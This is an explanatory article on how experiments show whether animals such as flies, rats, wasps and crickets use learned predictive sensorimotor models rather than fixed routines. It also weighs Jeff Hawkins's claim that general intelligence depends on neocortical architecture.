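# Predictive sensorimotor models in animals, and whether general intelligence depends on the neocortex

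## What do "predictive model", "neocortex" and "general intelligence" mean?

A predictive sensorimotor model is an internal representation of part of the body or surroundings that an animal or machine uses to predict what it will sense as it moves. For example, a person reaching for a cup in a dark room relies on such a model. They can't see their hand, and signals from its muscles and joints reach the brain after a delay, yet they know roughly where the hand is and close their fingers at about the right moment.

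Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the research company Numenta, holds that in mammals this kind of ability lies in the repeated circuit of the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain, and that machines must copy the principles of that circuit to be generally intelligent. The first claim at issue here is that many kinds of animals, not only mammals, use learned predictive models as well as fixed routines. The second is that general intelligence needs neocortical architecture. The two claims are in some tension, because the more widely learned prediction occurs in animals without a neocortex, the less prediction alone can explain what the neocortex adds. Both also depend on terms that different fields use in different ways.

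### Internal models and forward models

In *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995) tested how well eight men could locate a hand they couldn't see, over 300 trials each. In each trial, the man saw his arm for two seconds, then the light went out and he moved his hand left or right along a line until he heard a tone. He then used a trackball in the other hand to put a cursor where he thought his thumb was. On some trials a motor pushed the moving hand along, and on others it resisted. The men overestimated how far they had moved, and the error grew to a peak of 0.9 cm after about one second, then slowly shrank. A push increased the overestimate and resistance reduced it, but neither changed how much the guesses varied.

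A brain could locate the hand from sensation alone, from its own motor commands alone (a form of dead reckoning), or from both. Neither source by itself reproduces an error that rises and then falls. A combination does, and Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, in *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*, a companion paper, write it as one equation:

rate of change of x̂ = Ax̂ + Bu + K(y − Cx̂)

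Here x̂ is the estimated position and velocity of the hand, u is the force acting on it (including the motor command), and y is the incoming sensation. A and B describe how the arm moves, and C relates the state of the arm to what the person should feel. The first two terms give the prediction, the bracket is the difference between actual and expected sensation, and K sets the weight of that difference. The estimate is still good just after the light goes out, so the model relies mostly on prediction at first, then shifts to sensation as errors accumulate. To produce any overestimate, the researchers had to make the model exaggerate the force on the arm, a choice they support with separate evidence that people under-reach when they point. This assumption partly determines the size of the error, so the error's rise and decline are better evidence than its size.

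An internal model, in the sense that motor control research gives the term, is any such inner stand-in for the body or the world that an animal uses for prediction or control. The predicting part of the equation is a forward model, which in general form is:

predicted next state = f(current state, motor command)

A forward model predicts the result of a motor command. If the hand is 20 cm short of a cup and the command is to extend the arm, the model predicts where the hand will be a moment later. An inverse model computes the command needed for a desired result, such as how hard to straighten the elbow so that the hand reaches the cup. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* points out that the two cancel out when connected in series, because the forward model outputs the same trajectory that the inverse model received.

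A forward model has to receive the motor command, which reaches it as a duplicate called an efference copy. When the brain commands the arm to extend, it also sends a copy of that command to the circuit that makes the prediction. Prediction error is the difference between the predicted sensation and the actual one, as when a person reaches for a handle and their fingers close on air. Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark bedroom by tracking their steps and turns.

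Predictive models are useful partly because sensory feedback is slow. According to *Physiology of Cerebellar Reserve*, feedback about a limb's state is about 100 milliseconds old, too late to guide a fast movement. A forward model also lets an animal cancel the sensations its own movement causes, so any that remain must come from outside. The evidence that animals perform this computation is stronger than the evidence that any particular tissue performs it. *InFoRM*, a 2026 paper proposing a combined forward and inverse model, still describes internal models as "hypothetical functional centres".

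### Learned, predictive and model-based

Writers on animal behaviour often conflate three contrasts. One, between learned and inherited behaviour, concerns where the behaviour comes from. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) uses a 1968 account of the digging wasp as an example of inherited rigidity. The wasp measures the hole in which it will put a larva and its prey, and if it is interrupted at any point in the sequence, it starts again from the beginning. In this fixed routine, inheritance determines which action follows which stimulus, and experience does not change that mapping.

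A predictive system acts on an estimate of input that has not arrived yet, while a reactive system responds to input it has already received. A thermostat is reactive because it switches on the heating only once the room is cold.

The terms model-based and model-free come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, and describe how an agent picks its actions. A model-based agent works out where each option would lead and compares the outcomes. A model-free agent picks the action that past rewards have taught it to use in that situation, without considering the consequences. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024), the white paper for the software that grew out of Hawkins's theory, proposes model-based choice in unfamiliar settings, with model-free skills taking over some tasks after practice because they are quick.

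These properties come apart. An animal may hatch with a nerve connection that dampens its hearing whenever it calls; the connection anticipates a sensation, and the animal learned none of it. A commuter who turns towards the old office a week after changing jobs shows the opposite combination, a learned habit with no forecast of where the turn leads. And the men in Wolpert's experiment predicted where their hands were without weighing one action against another, so evidence that an animal predicts is not yet evidence that it plans. (Model-free learners do often forecast reward. Prediction error in the motor-control sense concerns sensation.)

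The word "model" can be used very broadly. In Numenta's *Conversation with Jeff Hawkins*, a podcast interview, Hawkins says that anything that acts has a model, even a bacterium that turns towards a chemical gradient, and that the model may be hard-coded or even a lookup table. By that definition, many animals trivially have models. The narrower claim worth testing is that they have learned models that make predictions.

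### The parts of the brain

The cerebrum, which makes up most of the brain in mammals and birds, has an upper part, the pallium, and a lower part, the subpallium. The largest component of the subpallium is the striatum, which belongs to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help to select actions and form habits. The subpallium has changed little in evolution. In *Cognition without Cortex*, Güntürkün and Bugnyar (2016) think it likely that the basic circuitry of most of the subpallium is similar from lampreys to humans and dates back to a common ancestor about 535 million years ago.

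The pallium differs far more between groups. In mammals, its largest part is the neocortex, a sheet with six layers of cells over most of its extent. Birds, whose lineage split from that of mammals roughly 300 million years ago, have a large pallium made of clusters of neurons with no obvious layers. Reptiles, amphibians and fish have pallia of other forms. The pallium also includes the hippocampus, which supports memory for places and events. Birds have a hippocampus, and anatomists have proposed counterparts in the other vertebrate classes. Insects, spiders and octopuses have none of these structures because their brains evolved separately.

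The cerebellum sits at the back of the brain, outside the cerebrum, and all jawed vertebrates have one. Researchers think it probably contains the forward model for movement. *Physiology of Cerebellar Reserve* describes how motor areas of the neocortex issue a command and an efference copy of it travels through the brainstem to the cerebellum, which also receives slightly outdated sensory feedback. If that is right, the best-studied predictive model lies outside the neocortex even in humans, so Hawkins needs something more specific than prediction to make his case.

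*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) describes the neocortex as a repeated structure made of cortical columns. Each column is a vertical group of neurons, 300 to 600 micrometres wide, that respond to the same patch of skin or retina. Sensory signals arrive through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and many of them end in the column's layer 4. Layer 5 sends output to motor centres below the cortex. As far as anatomists know, every column has such an output, including columns in areas usually called sensory. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that copies of this one unit are the basis of mammalian intelligence. Hawkins's theory adds that each column learns models of whole objects by tracking a moving sensor in a reference frame, which is a coordinate system attached to a body, a place or an object. In a frame attached to a mug, for example,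 the rim keeps the same location when the mug moves.

### What counts as general intelligence

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, use "general intelligence" to mean broad and flexible ability. Burkart and colleagues define intelligence in animals as the ability to gain knowledge from the physical and social environment, use it in familiar and new settings, and solve novel problems. This definition does not refer to anatomy, so a crow can qualify by its behaviour. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises a common assumption behind such comparisons, that one general capacity varies by degree across the tree of life and evolved repeatedly in very different brains. Güntürkün and Bugnyar, who rate crows and parrots alongside apes, also concede that similar behaviour need not reflect the same mechanism. Meeting the definition can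 therefore show that a bird solves many kinds of problem, but not that it solves them as an ape does.

Research on human intelligence starts from a statistical regularity. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and factor analysis, a method for finding common sources of variation, extracts a single factor from the scores. Psychologists call it g. Burkart and colleagues put its share of the variation in test performance at around 40%. Several laboratories have looked for the same pattern in animals, with mixed results:

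- Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, tested 22 pigeons on learning picture pairs, reversing a learned choice, remembering across a delay, and reaction time. Without the reaction-time task, one g-like component appeared. With it there were two, which the birds' ages influenced, and not every bird completed every task.
- In mice, by the same authors' account, earlier experiments found a first factor that explained 38 to 43% of the variation.
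- Poirier (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between cognitive abilities and found an average of only 0.185, which gives rather weak support for general intelligence in animals.

Even if g were strong everywhere, it might not settle much. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and deny that we can infer from it how cognition works or evolved. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* adds that g describes a population and does not measure how general any one agent is. A thousand identical robots would yield no g, however capable they were, because they would not differ. So a g factor in pigeons is at best indirect evidence about whether a brain without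 a neocortex can be general.

AI researchers have borrowed from the same tradition, turning a theory about differences between people into a threshold for a single machine. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) set that threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and adapt human test batteries to check it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test validated on humans may not measure the same thing in an artificial system. The threshold would also exclude every non-human animal, including the mouse, which has a neocortex, so it is a poor tool for comparing brains.

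The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), measures a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, rather than by its skill. The measure takes into account the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how hard the generalisation was. If two systems have similar prior knowledge and equal practice on tasks they could not have known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. By this measure, an inherited routine is not evidence of an animal's intelligence, however well it works, and a machine that needs vast training data is rated less intelligent for it. Hawkins also often criticises AI for needing so much data, but Chollet's definition does not mention a cortex.

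In a forum thread titled *How Does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Fit into the TBP?*, Hawkins argues that the presence of intelligence should be judged by how a system works internally, and that definitions based on learning or on new tasks are too fuzzy. His earlier book *On Intelligence*, in a passage Morville quotes in *Mental Models*, describes prediction as the primary function of the neocortex and the foundation of intelligence. In the later Numenta interview he gave three criteria: the method by which a system learns its model of the world, the capacity of that model, and what the system has learned. The method must include a general-purpose reference frame, without which, he says, "you cannot be generally smart". He therefore considers a mouse's intelligence the same kind as a human's, on a much smaller scale. He compares the two to a toaster's chip and a laptop, which are both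 universal Turing machines, meaning that either could compute anything computable with enough memory and time.

The computer analogy also counts against Hawkins's criterion for intelligence. A machine is universal because of what it can compute, and Hawkins himself remarks that one could be built out of tinker toys, but his criterion for intelligence names a mechanism. If general intelligence means having general-purpose reference frames that a system learns through movement, then the claim that it needs them is true by definition, and a crow or a language model could pass every behavioural test and still not count as generally intelligent. The claim can be tested only if general intelligence is defined as the ability to learn and solve problems across many unfamiliar domains, with the mechanism left to be found by experiment.

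### Organ, circuit or principles

"Depends on the neocortex" is also ambiguous. Mammals think with a neocortex, which shows that it is one way of producing general intelligence. Saying that general intelligence depends on the neocortex rules out other ways, and different readings of the phrase rule out different alternatives.

If "neocortex" means the organ, one generally intelligent animal without a neocortex refutes the claim that general intelligence depends on it. Güntürkün and Bugnyar cite crows and parrots and conclude that advanced cognition cannot require a specific cortical architecture. Hawkins's argument about machines does not depend on this version of the claim, because machines have no tissue.

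The phrase may instead refer to the circuit, in whatever tissue it occurs. Intelligent behaviour in crows does not settle whether general intelligence depends on that circuit, because a bird could lack a neocortex and still have much of the same wiring. The same review reports that some scientists match the clusters of the bird pallium to cortical layers, and that parts of the pallium's sensory territories show a "hidden" layering like that of cortical circuits. For this meaning of the phrase, the relevant evidence comes from tracing connections between cells, and tests of behaviour help little.

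Finally, the phrase may refer to computational principles that could run on any substrate. Hawkins's group makes this claim about AI. Clay and colleagues say that their software need not simulate the electrical spikes of neurons and may depart from biology wherever an engineering solution works better; its first version stores objects as explicit graphs in three-dimensional space. This freedom makes the claim hard to refute, because a supporter could attribute almost any success to the principles. The claim becomes testable once someone lists the principles in advance, and Hawkins and colleagues name three that separate their approach from deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial networks by passing errors back through the whole network. Their system combines movement with sensation at every level, uses hierarchy to learn how objects are positioned relative to one another, and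 learns by local updates. A generally intelligent machine with none of these three features would count against the claim. A network that learned by passing errors back but formed its own reference frames would be harder to classify.

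## How can an experiment tell a learned model from a fixed routine?

Watching an animal succeed in familiar surroundings reveals little about how it does so. A wasp could stock its nest by predicting the results of its actions or by following an inherited sequence. Experimenters therefore change something that would affect the animal's behavior under one explanation but not the other. Their tests, each of which can mislead, include altering how a movement changes what the animal senses, withholding an expected stimulus and checking for a response anyway, blocking a familiar route or opening a new one, and making a reward worthless.

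### A fly with its head upside down

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt introduced the best-known test of prediction in an animal in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950). *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation* (Heisenberg and Wolf, 1979) describes the set-up. A hoverfly walked inside a cylinder lined with vertical black and white stripes. When the cylinder turned, the fly turned with it, which kept the stripes nearly still on its eyes. When the cylinder stood still, the fly turned freely. This is puzzling because a fly that turns left sees the stripes slide to the right, just as if the cylinder had turned right, so the same reflex should turn it back.

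To test whether the fly ignores its eyes while it turns, the experimenters twisted its head through 180 degrees, so that leftward motion registered as rightward and the reverse. The fly circled without stopping. If it had ignored its eyes during its own turns, it would have walked as before.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the fly compares what it sees with what its own command should make it see. If it turns 10° to the left, it expects the stripes to move 10° to the right. When they do, the difference is zero and the reflex is not triggered. With its head upside down, the fly still expects 10° to the right but sees 10° to the left. The difference is 20° to the left, and the reflex turns the fly further left, as it would if the cylinder were turning left. The extra turn produces another mismatch in the same direction, so the fly keeps circling.

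As Heisenberg and Wolf recount, Mittelstaedt pointed out a year later that the fly's behaviour did not require an efference copy. A plain reflex with no prediction also produces circling when its sign is reversed, because the correction that normally opposes a turn now adds to it. A fly with its head the right way up can still turn despite such a reflex if it commands a larger turn than it needs. If the reflex cancels four-fifths of every turn, a command for 50° produces a turn of 10°. The circling therefore shows that the fly is not blind during turns, but it does not rule out a plain reflex.

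Heisenberg and Wolf found better evidence in fruit flies. They glued each fly to a meter that measured its turning force, while a motor controlled the panorama around it. The flies produced bursts of force about half a second long, which match the sudden turns of free flight. If the panorama moved during a burst in the direction that the fly's turn would have made it appear to move, the fly did not respond. If it moved the opposite way, the fly made a fast, vigorous turning response. A blind fly would have responded to neither movement, and a fly with only a plain reflex would have responded to both. Heisenberg and Wolf therefore infer that an efference copy suppresses the response to visual motion only in the expected direction.

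This is good evidence of prediction, at least of a direction, but not of learning, because the connection between the command and the visual circuit could be inborn. The hoverfly's persistent circling is evidence against quick learning, since an animal that could relearn how its turns change its view would gradually stop.

### What learning would add

A learned forward model should change when the world does. Take an imaginary animal that turns its head towards a target 30° to one side, in a movement too quick for vision to correct. Its forward model contains a single number, the gain ĝ:

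predicted turn = ĝ × command

At first ĝ is 1, which is correct, so a command of 30 units turns the head 30°. An experimenter then attaches a motor that makes every turn half as large again, which raises the true gain to 1.5. The animal still chooses the command that its model says will give 30°, and overshoots to 45°. It then adjusts the gain by the delta rule, a standard formula for learning from errors:

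new ĝ = ĝ + 0.4 × (actual turn − predicted turn) ÷ command

With an arbitrary learning rate of 0.4, the correction after the first trial is 0.4 × 15 ÷ 30 = 0.2, which raises the gain to 1.2.

| Trial | Gain in the model | Command | Actual turn | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 30.0 | 45.0° | 15.0° |
| 2 | 1.20 | 25.0 | 37.5° | 7.5° |
| 3 | 1.32 | 22.7 | 34.1° | 4.1° |
| 4 | 1.39 | 21.6 | 32.3° | 2.3° |
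| 5 | 1.44 | 20.9 | 31.4° | 1.4° |

An animal could instead use a feedback controller, which turns the head slowly while the eyes detect a gap between gaze and target, and stops when the gap closes. This controller has no gain and predicts nothing. In ordinary conditions both animals end up facing the target. The feedback controller also succeeds with the motor attached, so coping with a changed world is not enough to show that an animal has a model.

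To tell the two apart, an experimenter can remove the motor without warning and hide the target as the movement begins. After enough practice the learner's gain is close to 1.5, so it issues a command of about 20 and stops 10° short. This aftereffect is in the opposite direction from its first mistake and fades by the same rule. The feedback controller has stored nothing from the motor trials. It does not fall short if the target stays visible, and if the target disappears it has no signal for when to stop, just as before the motor was added.

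An aftereffect shows that something stored has changed, though not necessarily a prediction. An animal that simply learned to issue smaller commands after overshooting could produce the same five rows. To test for a prediction, an experimenter can let the command go out, withhold the sensation that normally follows, and look for a response timed to the missing sensation. Electric fish suit this test well because researchers can record the command and block its sensory result. However, a sequence that simply runs on once started could also produce such a response. Training the animal with a new delay between movement and sensation helps distinguish the two, because a learned expectation should shift to the new time.

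### Tolman's rats

For much of the early twentieth century, the main alternative to the idea that animals learn models was stimulus-response theory, which held that experience ties a stimulus to an action. Its proponents' favourite analogy, according to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, was a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes Clark Hull's version, in which a reward strengthens the tie by reducing a drive such as hunger. In this account, a hungry rat that hears a tone, presses a lever and eats becomes more likely to press at the next tone, without expecting anything. Edward Tolman thought that rats instead learn what leads to what, and he called the result a cognitive map.

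Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik's latent-learning experiment, published in 1930, used three groups of hungry rats in a maze of 14 T-shaped units. The first group found food at the end every day, the second never did, and the third found it only from the eleventh day. By the twelfth day, the third group's errors had dropped to about the level of the first group's. These rats had apparently learned the maze earlier but had no reason to show it until there was food.

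Stimulus-response theorists could reply that food is not the only reward. Leaving the maze for the home cage might have strengthened the correct turns a little on every run, and food then gave the rats a motive to use habits they already had. The unfed rats did improve slightly, which fits this explanation. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory psychology textbooks, counts it as an error to write that these experiments proved reinforcement unnecessary. Learning also depends on what the rats do before the reward appears. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which different kinds of earlier exposure to a maze led to different rates of later learning. The paper explains such effects by a stored record of which places tend to follow which when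 the animal moves as it usually does. The animal can use this record to make predictions, but the record depends on its habits and is less flexible than a map.

Tolman and Honzik's detour experiment tested whether rats could infer that a block on one path also closed another. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) describes the maze. Three paths of different lengths led to food, and the two shorter ones joined before the end. The rats preferred path 1, the shortest. When a block closed only path 1, they backed up and took path 2. In the critical test, the experimenters moved the block to the stretch that paths 1 and 2 shared. Rats that had merely ranked the paths by habit should have tried path 2 next, while rats that knew the layout should have gone straight to path 3, the longest. Tolman and Honzik reported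 that the rats tended to go straight to path 3.

Martinet and colleagues reproduced the result with 40 simulated rats. In their program, a signal spreads backwards from the food through a network of connected places, and a block interrupts it, so the simulated rat follows the shortest route still open. The simulation shows that a map of connections is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that real rats use one. The first choice after the block moves is the most informative, because a rat that tries path 2 and fails can learn to avoid it. However, according to *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, most detour studies test the same individuals repeatedly, and several have found that the animals improve.

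Tolman's most famous test, run with Ritchie and Kalish in 1946, gave rats the chance to take a shortcut. The experimenters trained 56 female rats to cross a platform and follow a runway with several right-angled turns to food. A lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. They then blocked the runway and opened 18 straight paths around the platform, one of which led almost directly to where the food had been. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reports that 19 of the 53 rats that made a choice took that path, or 36%, against a chance level of 8.3%. The scoring raised that share somewhat, because the experimenters excluded the six leftmost paths and counted a rat's second choice if it first chose one of those.

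Most later experiments have not reproduced the result. Duvelle and Grieves collected 47 experiments from 13 published studies of rats, monkeys and humans, including the original, and found a preference for the shortcut in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% the subjects preferred paths next to the blocked one, and in 26% they had no preference. The review considers differences in rats, training and apparatus, but none of them explains why the first experiment came out so differently. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that this maze is a poor way to demonstrate cognitive maps, though they do not reject the maps themselves, which have other support.

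An animal could reliably take a shortcut without a map of its surroundings, either by walking towards a landmark it can see or by using path integration to find the direction of the food. Path integration still requires an internal estimate of position, so it would count against a mere chain of learned turns. Failure to take the shortcut is also ambiguous, because people can evidently know where something is and still not take the direct path to it. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, ran people through a virtual copy of the maze. Duvelle and Grieves note that the group which took the shortcut most often was no better than the others at pointing to the goal afterwards.

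Neither side won the wider dispute. Tolman's laboratory also built a plus-shaped maze, in which rats could learn either to go to a place or to make a particular turn. To find out which a rat has learned, an experimenter can train it to find food in the west arm from the north, then start it from the south. A rat that has learned the place goes west again, while one that has learned the turn goes east. Goodman's review concludes that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on the amount of training, the visual surroundings and the animal's emotional state. The same rat can therefore go to the learned place in one experiment and repeat the learned turn in another.

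### Making the reward worthless

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal acts because of what it expects to get. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food less appealing away from the lever, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever, where pressing no longer delivers food. The rat should press less if it expects the food, but as much as before if it has only a stimulus-response habit, because nothing has happened at the lever to weaken that habit.

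Experimenters must withhold the food during the test, because a rat that received the spoiled food when it pressed could learn to stop from the unpleasant result, as Hull's theory would allow. They also often train the rat to perform two actions, each for a different food, and spoil only one of the foods. If the rat then avoids only the action that earned the spoiled food, a general loss of appetite can't explain the change.

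Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1981 that rats pressed a lever less for a food they had come to associate with illness. Adams then found that rats with much longer training kept pressing. Continued pressing therefore shows that a habit controls the action at that moment, but the rat may still know what the lever delivers. Pressing less shows that the animal connects an action with its outcome and uses the outcome's current value, which is the core of model-based choice. It does not show that the animal predicts the sensations of a movement from moment to moment, as the person reaching for a cup in the dark does. An animal could pass this test and fail the test with the motor, or the reverse.

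### The digger wasp

Philosophers and computer scientists have long used the digging wasp, Burkart and colleagues' example of inherited rigidity, as the model of a mindless routine. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the example to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. A female *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. While she was inside alone, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She brought it back to the entrance and went in alone again. He repeated this forty times with one wasp, and she never changed her method.

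Fabre also reported that at another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. He treated these wasps as exceptions, which suited his belief that God had fixed each species' instincts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with a related wasp, which stopped making the extra visit after they had moved her prey four times. A 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells reported Fabre's repetitive wasps and the Peckhams' result in one paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who listed that book among his references, retold only the repetitive case in 1963 and didn't name Fabre. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that only seems intelligent.

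Later experiments gave mixed results. Baerends found up to 20 repetitions in one species, but Teschner found no more than three or four in another. In the most systematic study, Jane Brockmann (1985) tested 31 wasps by placing the prey at up to 15 positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Some repeated visits have a use. Teschner noted that some wasps go inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought that re-entering the nest helps keep the prey from getting stuck when the wasp pulls it in.

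Keijzer is right that the popular story is false as a general account of these wasps, but a wasp that breaks the loop doesn't necessarily have a model of what the experimenter is doing. A response can also weaken with repetition, and the Peckhams' wasp gives some reason to suspect this. She broke the loop after four moves on the first day, four on the next and seven on the last, so she showed no sign of having kept what she learned. Another part of Baerends's work provides better evidence of memory. His wasps looked after several nests at once, and by changing the number of caterpillars in artificial nests, he showed that a single inspection of a nest determined how much food a wasp brought to it later that day and even the day after. One animal can evidently run a persistent routine at the burrow entrance and also keep an updated record of its nests, so it is a mistake to label the whole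 animal "fixed" or "flexible".

### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it, a rule psychologists call Morgan's canon. Under this rule, anyone who claims that a rat has a map must first exclude landmarks, smells and learned turns. Morgan later added that the rule allows the higher explanation where independent evidence shows that the animal has the faculty.

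Critics object that the canon favours simple mechanisms without evidence that animals have them. Animals didn't necessarily evolve the mechanisms that psychologists find easiest to describe, and it isn't always clear which explanation is simpler, since a single map can replace dozens of separate stimulus-response links. The history of *Sphex* supports the objection, because writers repeated the mechanical version for decades although the contrary results were in print. Tests of Tolman's maze experiment support it too. Critics of that experiment long suspected that the rats had merely run towards the lamp, which is the explanation the canon would favour, but when later experimenters moved the lamp, rats almost never chose the paths leading to it. The map explanation did no better in those replications.

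Simplicity is most useful for designing the next experiment. A plain reflex was a simpler explanation of how Mittelstaedt's hoverfly behaved than prediction was, and it fitted the data equally well. Researchers could choose between the two explanations, at least in fruit flies, only after Heisenberg and Wolf moved the panorama both with and against a fly's intended turn, because a plain reflex would have responded to both movements.

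## Do insects, spiders and octopuses learn predictive models?

Webb (2004), in *Neural mechanisms for prediction*, asked whether insects have forward models. Insects face the same problems that led researchers to look for such models in people. A cockroach running from a predator has to know where its legs are before it can send them the right command, and a flying insect has to tell visual motion caused by its own turn from motion caused by a gust. Webb looked for motor commands that change how the insect processes the specific sensation they are about to cause, with the size and timing of the change matched to that sensation. An inborn connection could produce such a match, but it could not adjust when the link between movement and sensation changes. Webb also looked for signs of this adjustment.

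Crickets came closest at the time. A male sings by closing his wings, and the sound is loud enough to dull his own hearing. During each burst of sound, a signal tied to the song command inhibits neurons in his auditory pathway. The inhibition is timed to match the sound's arrival, which keeps him sensitive to other males singing nearby. However, it does not grow with the size of the wing movement, so the cricket's nervous system predicts when the sound will come but apparently not how loud it will be.

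Movement can change an animal's sensitivity mechanically, without a copied command. Some of a cockroach's wind-sensitive neurons respond less during flight, partly because the sensors at its rear change position and pinch the nerve. Other neurons fire in time with the wingbeat because the sensors swing, the wings make wind, and the motor centres send a signal. Only that signal is an efference copy, and an experimenter could not have identified it by recording the rhythm alone.

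There was less evidence for learning. Webb cites locusts and fruit flies in flight simulators that adjusted the strength of their steering when experimenters altered the visual feedback. Crickets with damaged wind sensors corrected the direction of their escape runs, but only if they had moved about freely and felt the results. Like the imaginary animal that learned a new gain for its head turns, these insects may have adjusted their commands without changing any prediction.

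### Self-produced motion in the fly's visual system

Heisenberg and Wolf inferred an efference copy from how fruit flies steer. Physiologists have since recorded it inside the visual system. They fixed a fly in place, let it beat its wings, and measured the voltage of single neurons that respond to motion of the whole scene. One such neuron, on the right side of the brain, is excited when the scene moves right, as it does when the fly turns left. During spontaneous left turns the neuron received an inhibitory input, and during right turns an excitatory one. Each input opposed the visual response that the turn would normally produce. The inputs appeared even when the fly faced a blank, evenly lit screen, so the image could not have caused them, and they arrived at about the time the visual response would have begun.

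In neurons tuned to small objects, however, the signal arrived about 70 milliseconds after the wings had moved, late enough that it could have been sensory feedback from the turn.

*Quantitative Predictions Orchestrate Visual Signaling in Drosophila* (2017) goes further than the cricket work because it covers the size of the predicted signal as well as its timing. A fly rotates around several axes at once when it banks into a turn. The motor signals cancelled the neurons' expected response to rotation around the main axis of the turn and left them sensitive to rotation around the others. The neurons could therefore still respond if a gust tipped the fly mid-turn, which would be impossible if the motor signals shut off the whole visual channel.

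The fly doesn't seem to use such a precise prediction in every turn. *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers* (Fischer and Schnell, 2022) reports that when flies turned to escape an expanding shape, like an approaching predator, an inhibitory efference copy acted in only some of the panorama-sensitive neurons. It suppressed their responses whichever way the fly turned. *A visual efference copy-based navigation algorithm in Drosophila for complex visual environments* (Canelo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes separate measurements of how flies turn towards a moving bar, away from a moving spot, and along with a moving grating. It then presents three simulated flies, built to predict what happens when an object moves in front of a patterned background.

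In one simulation, the responses added together, so the stabilising reflex resisted every turn towards the bar. In another, a graded efference copy subtracted the background motion that the turn should cause. In the third, any turn towards or away from an object switched the background reflex off. Real flies, which hung from a magnet and could rotate freely, turned just as far whatever the background, and Canelo and colleagues concluded that the all-or-none version fitted best. Such a switch requires only a signal that a turn is under way. The journal's reviewers judged the support incomplete, because the work included no neural recordings and the model left out the fly's rapid spontaneous turns, which gave the best evidence of graded cancellation. Flies may well use an all-or-none switch for some manoeuvres and graded cancellation for others.

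*A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* (Campbell, Lin and Krapp, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that insects control their movements with an inner feedback loop that stabilises the body and an outer loop around it. Like the hoverfly's reflex, the inner loop would oppose deliberate turns as well as accidental ones.

Webb had found it surprisingly hard to name cases in which anyone had traced the wiring from motor output back to sensory areas. Wiring diagrams have changed that. *The connectome of an insect brain* maps the connections in a fruit fly larva's brain, including the neurons that carry commands out of it. Among the neurons that run to the nerve cord, 37% also connect to other brain neurons on the way, as do 66% of those that run to the region controlling the mouthparts. Through these connections, copies of commands could reach the dopamine neurons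 of the larva's learning centre, the mushroom body. Webb had singled out the mushroom body as a place where insects might learn to predict, in a role like that of the vertebrate cerebellum. Recordings are needed to find out whether the larva uses these copies to learn what its movements will feel like.

### Dragonflies

A dragonfly waits on a perch until an insect passes overhead, then flies up and catches it from below, usually in under half a second. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* gives success rates of 83 to 97%. The dragonfly heads for the place where the prey is going to be, which looks like prediction but need not be. A pursuer can reach a meeting point without ever computing it by a rule called proportional navigation, which also guides missiles:

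turning rate = N × rate at which the direction to the target rotates

Here N is a constant. If the target's bearing stays the same as it gets nearer, the two are on a collision course and the pursuer flies straight on. If the bearing drifts, the pursuer turns until the drift stops, using only feedback.

*Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller* (Fabian, Sumner and colleagues, 2018) reconstructed the hunting flights of robber flies and killer flies in three dimensions and found that a guidance rule called proportional navigation accounts for them. The rule also fits dragonfly flight paths, but the review of dragonfly flight reports that several other guidance rules fit them equally well, so the path alone can't show how the animal steers.

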